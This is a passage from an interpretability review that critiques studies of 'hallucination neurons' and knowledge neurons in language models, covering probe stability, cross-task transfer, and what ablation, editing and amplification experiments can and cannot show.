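Cavus and colleagues conclude that silencing the selected neurons has a statistically significant effect that random neurons do not reproduce. The p-values are below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, but the test compares the silenced model with the unchanged one and doesn't involve the random neurons. In Gemma, silencing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, more than half of the 2.4 points lost with the selected neurons. The difference is one point, or five questions in 500, and they don't report how much the random result varies.

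In MedGemma, the random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the 0.9-point drop from the selected neurons. If random neurons can change accuracy that much, the drop is unremarkable. It amounts to four or five questions in 500, which is hardly enough for a p-value of 0.026 unless the test pooled all five seeds. If the seeds reused the same questions, pooling would count much of the same evidence several times.

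The direction of the effect is also a problem for the mechanism reading. Silencing neurons that cause hallucination should reduce wrong answers, or at least not add any, but it lowered accuracy. Doubling the neurons' activations lowered accuracy too, which looks more like mild damage from any disturbance than like control over hallucination. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for a general loss of ability.

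The original account could still be right if silencing the neurons makes the model refuse more questions, including some it would otherwise have answered correctly. The scoring rule would count those refusals as wrong. Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers would show whether this happened.

### Six kinds of task

Vaddi and Vaddi compared six tasks that differ much more from each other: answering trivia questions, matching a legal case to the right holding, classifying the sentiment of financial news, answering school science questions, making moral judgments, and detecting vulnerable code. They ran five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions per task, trained an L1 probe for each task, and tested every probe on all six tasks.

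The probes' average AUROC was 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. All five models had a gap, from 0.16 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.29 in Phi-3.5-mini. Some pairs of tasks transferred better than average, such as law to science (0.698) and science to law (0.722). Others did much worse than guessing. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgments, so it mostly ranked right answers above wrong ones. Some tests had as few as 26 answers, but this one had 66, and a score that low would be very unlikely by chance.

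Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains have different populations of hallucination neurons. But they don't report how much the neurons selected for different domains overlap, so their conclusion is based on the probes' failure to transfer between domains.

They report overlap only between probes trained for the same task with different random seeds, and they don't explain what the seed changed. The overlap averaged 0.467, almost the same as Cavus and colleagues' figure for TriviaQA. If the seed affected neither the data nor the penalty strength, the probe should have selected the same neurons every time, unless the fitting stopped before reaching the single best solution.

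Silencing the selected neurons changed the error rate on the same task by only 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it even less.

### Why the two studies disagree about transfer

Cavus and colleagues tested each probe in Gemma 3 4B on the other two question sets without retraining it. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
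|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

In all six transfers, the probe ranked answers at least somewhat better than chance, but measuring only accuracy would have made the BioASQ probe's transfers look like complete failures. Its balanced accuracy was 0.502 on TriviaQA and 0.500 on NQ-Open, because the cutoff it had learned on BioASQ did not work on either dataset.

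That may partly explain why *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found poor transfer in a Gemma model. It measured how much a probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. On new question sets, the Llama model's probes kept 81% of this advantage on average, while the Gemma model's probes did worse than this baseline guess. Llama also had the smallest gap in Vaddi and Vaddi's study, so transfer probably depends on the model as well.

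The low transfer that Vaddi and Vaddi found is probably due mainly to their choice of tasks. A different measure can't explain it, because they also used AUROC. The three question sets in the Gemma study all consist of factual questions. In five of Vaddi and Vaddi's six tasks, the model chooses from a fixed list of answers, and every wrong choice counts as a hallucination. A model that labels a neutral sentence about a company's earnings "positive" is therefore counted as hallucinating, even though it hasn't invented a fact.

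In such tasks, a probe can predict errors without any information about truth. Suppose a model answers "yes" to half the questions in one task and is right on 80% of its "yes" answers but only 40% of its "no" answers. A neuron that is active whenever the model is about to answer "no" then predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.71. If the two accuracies were swapped in another task, the same neuron would have an AUROC of 0.29.

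Vaddi and Vaddi interpret the results below 0.5 as evidence that hallucination signals can be opposite in different domains. In all three of their most notable cases, they tested a probe on moral judgments, where the model chooses between two answers, so a bias toward one answer is a simpler explanation. To check, they could train and test the probes only on questions where the model gave the same answer.

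The type of task can matter even when the subject stays the same. All the questions in *Readable but Not Controllable* are medical. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one set of multiple-choice exam questions reached an AUROC of 0.762 on a second set, close to the 0.785 of a probe trained on the second set itself. A probe trained on PubMedQA, which contains yes/no/maybe questions about research papers, reached only 0.543 on the second set. The pattern is not uniform across models and datasets, but it suggests that domain alone does not explain what limits transfer.

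In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that probes for correct answers in Qwen 2.5 7B transferred well among three sets of factual questions but not to or from mathematics or BioASQ. The BioASQ result conflicts with that of Cavus and colleagues, whose TriviaQA probe did better on BioASQ than on TriviaQA. Azizian and colleagues also trained L1 probes on coordinates of the hidden state. Pairs of tasks that transferred well shared more than 30% of the selected coordinates, while most pairs shared less than 15%.

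The two hallucination studies also score neurons differently. Cavus and colleagues use the original CETT. Vaddi and Vaddi multiply a neuron's activation by the length of its column in the down-projection, but they keep the sign and do not divide by the length of the layer's output. The difference could easily change which neurons a probe selects. *Readable but Not Controllable* compared CETT with a simpler score based on part of each neuron's activation. The two lists of the 50 best neurons overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.04, but the AUROCs of probes based on the two scores differed by at most about 0.005. The choice of score may therefore explain little of the difference in transfer, though it makes lists of neurons hard to compare between studies.

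Those nearly equal AUROCs are less impressive than they look, because the study pooled four question sets with very different error rates. For Meditron-7B, one of its models, a detector that used only each question's source set would have an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the best probe. Many different groups of neurons could probably distinguish exam questions from questions about research papers.

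### Transfer without shared neurons

The NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although the two question sets had no selected neuron in common. This is possible because transfer depends on whether two probes give similar outputs, and they can do so while reading different neurons. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured this similarity for probes that detect false statements and lies. For two probes with weights a and b, they computed

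similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on those data. In Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets. Ordinary cosine similarity, which compares the weights and ignores correlations between coordinates, explained only 56%.

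Suppose two probes each sum the activations of ten neurons and have no neurons in common. The cosine similarity of their weights is zero. But if every pair of the twenty neurons has a correlation of 0.3, the probes' outputs have a correlation of 0.81. So two probes can agree closely even if no two of their neurons have a correlation near the 0.7 threshold.

Successful transfer is therefore evidence of a shared signal but not of shared neurons. A more direct test is to keep the selected neurons and train new weights for them on the new task. *NeuroActiSep* selected neurons on CounterFact, a collection of simple factual prompts, then trained new classifiers on those neurons for TriviaQA. Selection helped mainly in very small sets. Random neurons were competitive in larger sets, so this is only limited evidence that the choice of neurons carries over to a new task.

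### Failed transfer without separate mechanisms

A failed transfer can also have more than one explanation. Suppose that neuron G averages one standard deviation higher on wrong answers than on right ones in both of two tasks. Neuron C averages two standard deviations higher on wrong answers in the first task and two lower in the second, perhaps because it signals that the model is about to say "no". The noise in the two neurons is independent and normally distributed.

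The best linear probe for the first task uses both neurons, G and C, and has an AUROC of 0.94 on that task but only 0.17 on the second. Both tasks share the signal in G, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.76 on either one. The best probe for the second task also uses G and C, but with the sign of C's weight reversed. Poor transfer between the tasks in Vaddi and Vaddi could therefore occur even if the selected neurons were exactly the same.

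If we train one probe on both tasks together, the effects of C cancel out, and the probe relies on G. Ying and colleagues found something similar in a real model. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all their datasets did well on all of them. They conclude that a probe can transfer poorly even when a general signal exists, because the probe missed it.

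However, a joint probe can succeed even if the model has no single general signal. Adding up unrelated detectors, one per task, can give a probe that works on every task in its training data. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as the sum of separately trained probes. Their joint probes did much worse on tasks left out of training, which are a harder test.

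A general signal might also have little to do with how the model produces its answers. When Ying and colleagues changed activations along directions specific to one domain, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Changing them along the general direction made the model slightly worse by this measure.

### When the same neurons do return

Selection is sometimes more stable than it was for H-Neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trained L1 probes to recognize AI-written text from 9,216 coordinates of BERT's hidden states. They fitted 15 probes for each of six text generators. For each generator, the average overlap between the coordinates selected in different fits was 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.005 or less for random sets. The overlap was high partly because Blicharz and Grunwald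 picked the penalty strength that gave the most stable selection, and partly because the training sets for different fits shared most of their texts.

Coordinates outside the stable set were also informative, since a probe on all 9,216 remained largely accurate after Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected coordinates with their averages. BERT does not detect AI-written text, so this experiment concerns only the information available to a probe. The sets for different generators had an overlap of only about 0.07, but the selected coordinates retained 86 to 94% of the full set's performance on unseen families of generators.

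*NeST* (2026) reports that its selection of safety neurons was stable across random seeds and across two datasets of harmful prompts. The probes had to distinguish both sets of harmful prompts from the same benign prompts, which would make the overlap between the selected neurons higher than with entirely new data.

A stable selection also doesn't necessarily pick out the parts the model depends on. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to rank the rows of weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B by importance. It compared rankings based on 8 and 128 text samples, then set the lowest-ranked 30% of rows to zero. Ranking rows by their average activation was very stable, with an overlap of 0.93 between the two sample sizes, but zeroing the lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to about 140,000. Integrated gradients had a lower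 overlap of 0.76, yet zeroing the rows it ranked lowest gave a perplexity of only 98.

### Results that would support each reading

The mechanism reading would be more plausible if the same neurons were selected again on new questions from several kinds of task. The researchers would need to separate refusals from false answers and check that the probe wasn't just detecting which option the model had chosen. If neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected in 90% of fits for trivia, biomedical and legal questions, but rarely when the same procedure was used for unrelated properties, it would be a good candidate for part of a shared mechanism. So far, no neuron has appeared in all three of Gemma's sets, even though all three involve factual questions.

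If the regularization reading is right, a close correlate will usually replace a neuron that drops out. About four in ten of the neurons selected for TriviaQA changed between bootstrap samples, but Cavus and colleagues don't report what replaced them.

If the replacements were only loosely correlated with the neurons they replaced, the distributed reading would be more likely. Under that reading, larger sets of neurons should also transfer better, because combining many neurons averages out the quirks of each one. A probe that used several hundred neurons should then do clearly better on a new question set than one that used ten, even if both did about equally well on the original questions.

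Researchers could test the redundancy reading by repeatedly removing the selected neurons and training a new probe on the rest. The reading would gain support if each new set had an AUROC near 0.81 on TriviaQA and transferred to BioASQ about as well as the first. If performance instead declined gradually over twenty sets, that would suggest that many neurons carry the signal, some more strongly than others.

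## Does changing the neurons show that the behavior runs through them?

If a probe selects the same neurons on every new set of questions, those neurons reliably contain information about the behavior, but the model might not use that information to produce its answers. Researchers have to change the neurons to find out whether it does. What they can conclude depends on how they change the neurons and what they compare the result with.

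### Information that is present and information that is used

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, measured both things for the same components. They studied grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number in multilingual BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not coordinates of z. They ranked these coordinates in three ways. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second added coordinates one at a time to a probe that assumes normally distributed activations. The third used no probe and sorted the coordinates by how much each one's average differs between, for example, present-tense and past-tense words.

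In most cases, setting about 400 of the top coordinates (out of 768) to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, had no effect on the output. The model's task was to reproduce a word already in its input, so it probably had plenty of other information to use.

Shifting the coordinates worked much better. Antverg and Belinkov moved each one toward its average for the opposite property:

new h_j = h_j + α_j × (average for the new value − average for the old value)

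The factor α_j is 8 for the top coordinate and decreases to 0 at the bottom of the ranking. Shifting 50 coordinates for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 37% of the model's outputs to the same word with a different gender. The total error rate was 49%, so about three in four errors were the intended gender change. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates caused errors in only 1% of cases, and none were the intended change. Shifting coordinates can therefore affect the output even when zeroing them has almost no effect, although a factor of 8 pushes some of them far beyond their usual values.

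The ranking based on normal distributions gave the best predictions from a few coordinates but was mostly the weakest at changing the output. The ranking by averages usually came last in the prediction tests but had the most influence on the output. For Spanish grammatical number in the last layer, shifting 80 coordinates from the ranking by averages gave 40% errors of the intended kind, compared with 16% for 140 coordinates from the ranking based on normal distributions.

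This is good evidence that predictive components and influential ones can differ, but the ranking by averages may do better partly because of how the intervention works. The intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference in its averages, so the coordinates ranked highest are the ones that move furthest.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the best-known early claim that changing a few neurons locates a behavior. They looked for the neurons that BERT uses to complete statements such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they computed

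score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where w is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation. They kept neurons with high scores on most rewordings of a fact, which gave an average of 4.13 neurons per fact out of 36,864. The small number is partly their own choice, because they adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five.

Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. As a control, Dai and colleagues selected neurons by the size of their activations. Zeroing those lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so high activation alone doesn't explain the effect.

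The zeroing test is not fully independent of the method that selected the neurons. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals P(w) − P(0), the drop in probability when one zeroes that neuron alone. The method therefore selects neurons that have a large effect when zeroed, and the test then confirms that effect. The influence is real, but we would expect almost any search through 36,864 candidates to find some influential neurons. Dai and colleagues found better evidence in text they collected from the web, where the neurons were much more active on passages that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, than on passages that mentioned only the first.

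A 29% drop in probability may also leave the answer unchanged. If the right answer starts at 0.60, it falls to 0.43 and is probably still the model's first choice. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested this with grammar, where the right and wrong answers are clear. The same method found one neuron in BERT for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Zeroing them shifted the probabilities as expected but changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, the paper cites tests in which editing the selected neurons produced the desired answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

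Zeroing the plural neuron also made the model less likely to output "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but more often goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that the final decision depends on the rest of the model. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Knowledge Localization* that assigning each fact to a few neurons may be too rigid.

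### Edits that succeed in the wrong place

Altering a behavior by changing a component may not show that the behavior was located there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model could no longer name the city. They then restored the original output of a few neighboring feed-forward layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

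Next they used ROME, an editing method that changes one layer's down-projection matrix, to make the model state a false fact. In most layers, the success of an edit was nearly uncorrelated with how much probability the layer had restored, although the two should have risen together if edits worked best where the fact was. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the particular fact raised this to only 94.8%.

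These percentages are a little misleading, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the location of a fact to explain. More importantly, we can't use an edit that works at nearly every layer to find where the original information was. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and when they erased facts instead of replacing them.

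Successful edits can also fail to carry over to closely related prompts. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL output Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example where even a comparison with random components was misleading. Earlier researchers had made Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding fixed vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the method worked much worse on 16 random heads (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). Most researchers would have taken this as support for localization.

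They then used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With trained edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as all the heads together. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as editing every head, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The selected heads had seemed special because the original method used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors it added, so a head with a poor probe was also likely to get a vector that was mostly noise.

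The single-head edits were only partly local. Wang and Veitch restricted where the edits were applied, but in each layer the strength of the edit depended on the output of all 32 heads. Training an edit can also introduce a signal that the original model never had. The experiment therefore shows that edits in many places can control truthfulness, but not that the unedited model computes it in all of them. This objection is weaker for H-Neurons, because multiplying a neuron's activation by a fixed factor is much less flexible than a trained edit.

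### From "Scar" to "Simba"

Cammarata's essay for Goodfire includes a more recent demonstration with neurons. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. If the researchers remove a group of 18 neurons, it answers "Simba", the hero. According to Yavuz, the probability of "Scar" is 0.24 after removing these neurons, but 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. In the public account, Goodfire doesn't explain how it chose the group's size or what intervention it used, or report what smaller parts of the group do.

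Yavuz investigated such questions in smaller models, with groups of 12 neurons. Twelve neurons have 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, few enough to test them all. Every intervention changed the neurons only at the last token of the prompt.

The first study is the capital-cities study described near the start, in which Qwen3-0.6B chooses between two options labeled A and B. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons cut the margin by 27%, and the group also passed other common tests. Zeroing random neurons did nothing, and zeroing the same group cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. The effects of the individual neurons were almost perfectly additive, and one neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect for every question, even when Yavuz swapped the two options. These results look like good evidence of a mechanism for recalling capitals.

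Only the test with values from other capital questions showed that the neurons' signal was nearly constant. Those values left the margin unchanged even when the other question had a different correct letter. The neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.5 and typically differed from their average by about 0.12. The signal could be part of how the model handles any question with two options.

### How many of the neurons are needed

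The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model first has to identify Simba. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that each model could answer. Yavuz then set the 12 neurons to the values they had on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

An answer "flips" if the model starts to rank the intermediate name above the correct one. The last two rows of the table include only questions where the whole group flips the answer.

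| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers that flip with the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers that flip with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The whole group is rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In at least half of the cases for Llama and Gemma, one or two neurons were enough.

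Unlike in the first study, the neurons' effects depended on the question. On the original question, the margin fell by 150% to 190% (a 100% fall brings the two names level). When Yavuz used the same neurons on a different question, copying values from that question's own first step, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%. But the neurons don't simply represent the intermediate name, because giving them their values from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin by about 85% to 90%. Roughly half the effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer.

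The copied values also come from just before the model says "Simba". Some of the 12 neurons may only raise that word's score in the output. Copying their values would then change the answer without showing how the model gets from the film to the killer.

The separate flipping subsets are this study's most direct evidence against unique localization, but whether they exist depends heavily on the model's initial confidence. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger one. We would expect this even if the neurons worked the same way every time. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the margin by 0.6 logits. If the starting margin is 3, any six neurons flip the answer (3.6 logits), and so do the other six. If the margin is 5, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine drawn from 12 neurons must overlap. Yavuz's results were fairly close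 to additive in this way. Yavuz also chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the data.

Changing only one of these subsets flips the answer, which suggests that both contribute to the right answer, as in a distributed code. Like the two sets of heads in Mamba-2, they are not necessarily backups for each other. Zeroing gives clearer evidence of this than copying in values, because copied values may push the model so strongly toward "Simba" that even a working backup can't compensate.

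The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz drew only one random group per question and did not test Goodfire's own 18 neurons. The candidates were neurons with strong individual effects, so the method could miss neurons that matter only in combination. It would also miss any subset outside the 12 that flips the answer, so the numbers in the last row of the table are minimums. However, Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the margin and did not check that the model generated the other name for each.

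### Removing several sets at once

Removing one set of neurons can also make it look less important than it is. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported that separate sets of neurons can store the same fact, and that a model needs at least one of them to be active. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), Chen, Cao and colleagues looked for such sets in GPT-2 and Llama 2. They grouped knowledge neurons by the strength of the connections between them and kept each group that could express the fact on its own.

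For facts with two such sets in GPT-2, suppressing one set lowered the probability of the right answer by 7.9%, but suppressing both lowered it by 53%. Averaged across facts with different numbers of sets, suppressing some of the sets lowered it by 9.3%, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. A researcher who tested only one set would have concluded that it hardly mattered. Suppressing all the sets found by the older method lowered the probability by only 0.9% in GPT-2.

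These numbers suggest redundancy, but a distributed code can produce similar ones when the model starts out confident. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 98%, and each set contributes 2 of the 4. Removing one set lowers the probability to 88%, a relative fall of 10%. Removing both lowers it to 50%, a relative fall of 49%. The first removal seems to make little difference, even though the two sets contribute equally. If the model started with a low probability, this explanation would fail, and redundancy would be much more likely. Reporting the change in logits would help distinguish redundancy from a distributed code.

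Changing a whole group at once can also hide the effects of its members. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) replaced coordinates of feed-forward outputs (h, not z) with their averages while models did arithmetic. Replacing a few dominant coordinates often spoiled many of the same answers as replacing weaker ones, so removing a whole group may do little more than removing its strongest member. These overlapping coordinates aren't substitutes for one another, since removing any one of them can be enough to spoil the answer.

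Sovrano and colleagues ablated coordinates in groups, split the promising groups to search further, and compared the results with testing every coordinate separately. In Qwen2-7B, the group search found 120 of the 160 coordinates whose removal turned many right answers wrong, but only 11 of the 168 whose removal turned many wrong answers right. The corrections often disappeared when other coordinates were also removed, so they may depend more on a lucky disturbance than on removing the source of an error. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that silencing a neuron fixes hallucinations.

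### What each control rules out

Different controls address different alternative explanations, and passing one tells us little about the others.

| Control | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons, equally many in each layer | Whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect | Whether other informative neurons would have the same effect |
| Close correlates of the selected neurons | Whether it matters which of several similar neurons the probe picked | Whether a less similar set would do as well |
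| Values from matched inputs | Whether the behavior depends on how the neurons vary, or only on a constant signal | Whether other neurons carry the same information |
| Removing the set, then searching again | Whether other neurons can take over | Whether there are alternatives that the search missed |
| Unrelated tasks | Whether the intervention damages the model in general | Whether other neurons also control the behavior |

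The most common control is to change randomly chosen neurons instead of the selected ones. It is also the easiest to pass, because most neurons have little to do with any given behavior. A stricter control uses random neurons whose contributions are similar in size to those of the selected neurons. The comparison also needs more than one random draw. In the replication on MedGemma, silencing random neurons changed accuracy more than silencing the selected ones did.

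Correlated neurons are a much stricter control than random ones. If ablating the selected neurons has a large effect and ablating their closest correlates has none, the probe has found neurons that affect the behavior rather than merely predict it. If both ablations have the same effect, the result gives no reason to prefer the selected neurons to their correlates. Cavus and colleagues found close correlates for 19 of the 22 neurons that the probes selected in Gemma. They could have used these correlates as controls, but they compared the selected neurons only with random ones.

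A researcher could test the H-Neurons' role in hallucination with matched inputs. They would run the model on a question it gets wrong, but set the H-Neurons to the values they take on a question of the same form that it gets right. As a control, they could use values from another question that the model gets wrong. If the neurons carry a signal that makes the model invent answers, the first change should reduce invention and the second should do little. The first change wouldn't supply the right answer, so success would mean that the model answers "I don't know" more often, not that it is more accurate. If neither change had any effect but setting the neurons to zero did, the H-Neurons would resemble the 12 neurons for capital cities.

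To find backups like the heads in GPT-2, the new search has to use activations recorded while the first set is off, as in the study of safety neurons in models that take images.

Checks on general ability are most useful when they involve closely related tasks. When Antverg and Belinkov intervened on tense, they counted a change from "makes" to "made" as a success, but not a change to "prepared". Hase and colleagues measured whether editing a model's stored location for Paris also affected its output about Marseille. For H-Neurons, the closest equivalent is to check that the model still answers questions it could answer before and doesn't simply refuse more often.

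### Sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness

A set of neurons can be sufficient in two senses. The 12 neurons in Yavuz's second study were sufficient to change an answer while the rest of the model worked normally. The roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement were sufficient in a stronger sense, because they produced nearly the full preference for the right verb while all other neurons were held at their averages. Only the second result shows that a set can produce a behavior without the normal activity of the other neurons. To show this for hallucination, researchers would need to fix the other neurons at their values from questions the model answers correctly, then check whether the chosen set still makes the model invent an answer.

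To show that a behavior depends on a set of neurons, researchers have to remove the set and find that the behavior stops while related abilities stay intact. The result should hold for several kinds of removal, because setting the neurons to zero may also delete a constant signal that many behaviors need. H-Neurons have not passed such a test. Vaddi and Vaddi report that silencing them did not significantly change how often three models made up facts.

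If a set is necessary, the remaining neurons can't sustain the behavior by themselves, so no entirely separate set is sufficient in the stronger sense. But the set may not be unique. A second set could be just as necessary, as when two components must both work, or many sufficient sets could all share a few neurons. For example, the flipping subsets that Yavuz checked by generation in Qwen all shared two neurons. To claim uniqueness, researchers would need to search thoroughly, find no such alternatives, and show that the search could have found one. They could test this by planting a second working set in a small model and seeing whether the search detects it.

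### Why amplifying a neuron proves less than removing it

Removing a neuron can take away no more than it normally contributes, apart from any harm done by the unusual state, but amplifying it can add far more. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 logits in favor of a made-up answer, for a total of 10. Zeroing ten of them removes 0.1 logits, which will rarely change the answer. Multiplying their activations by 50 instead adds 4.9 logits, which could change many answers even though these ten neurons normally supply only 1% of the total.

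Later layers also read only the sum in the residual stream, whichever neurons produced it. Amplifying a neuron therefore tests how the model responds to more of the vector that the neuron writes, and amplifying any other neuron with a similar column in the down-projection would give a similar result. Scaling is a better test than adding a vector from outside, because a neuron with zero activation stays at zero. But it still doesn't show how much the model relies on the neuron at its normal activation.

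Amplifying a neuron may show that it can influence the behavior even when removing it has no visible effect because a backup takes over. A positive result from amplification is therefore evidence that the neuron can influence the behavior, but not that the behavior requires it.

In the H-Neuron experiments, the factor ranged from 0 to 3. If compliance drops as the factor falls from 1 to 0, that is evidence that the model normally relies on these neurons to some extent. If compliance rises as the factor goes from 1 to 3, that shows only that making the neurons more active than usual increases compliance. Reporting the two ranges separately, with correlated neurons as a control in each, would show how much of the published effect supports the claim that the behavior runs through these neurons.
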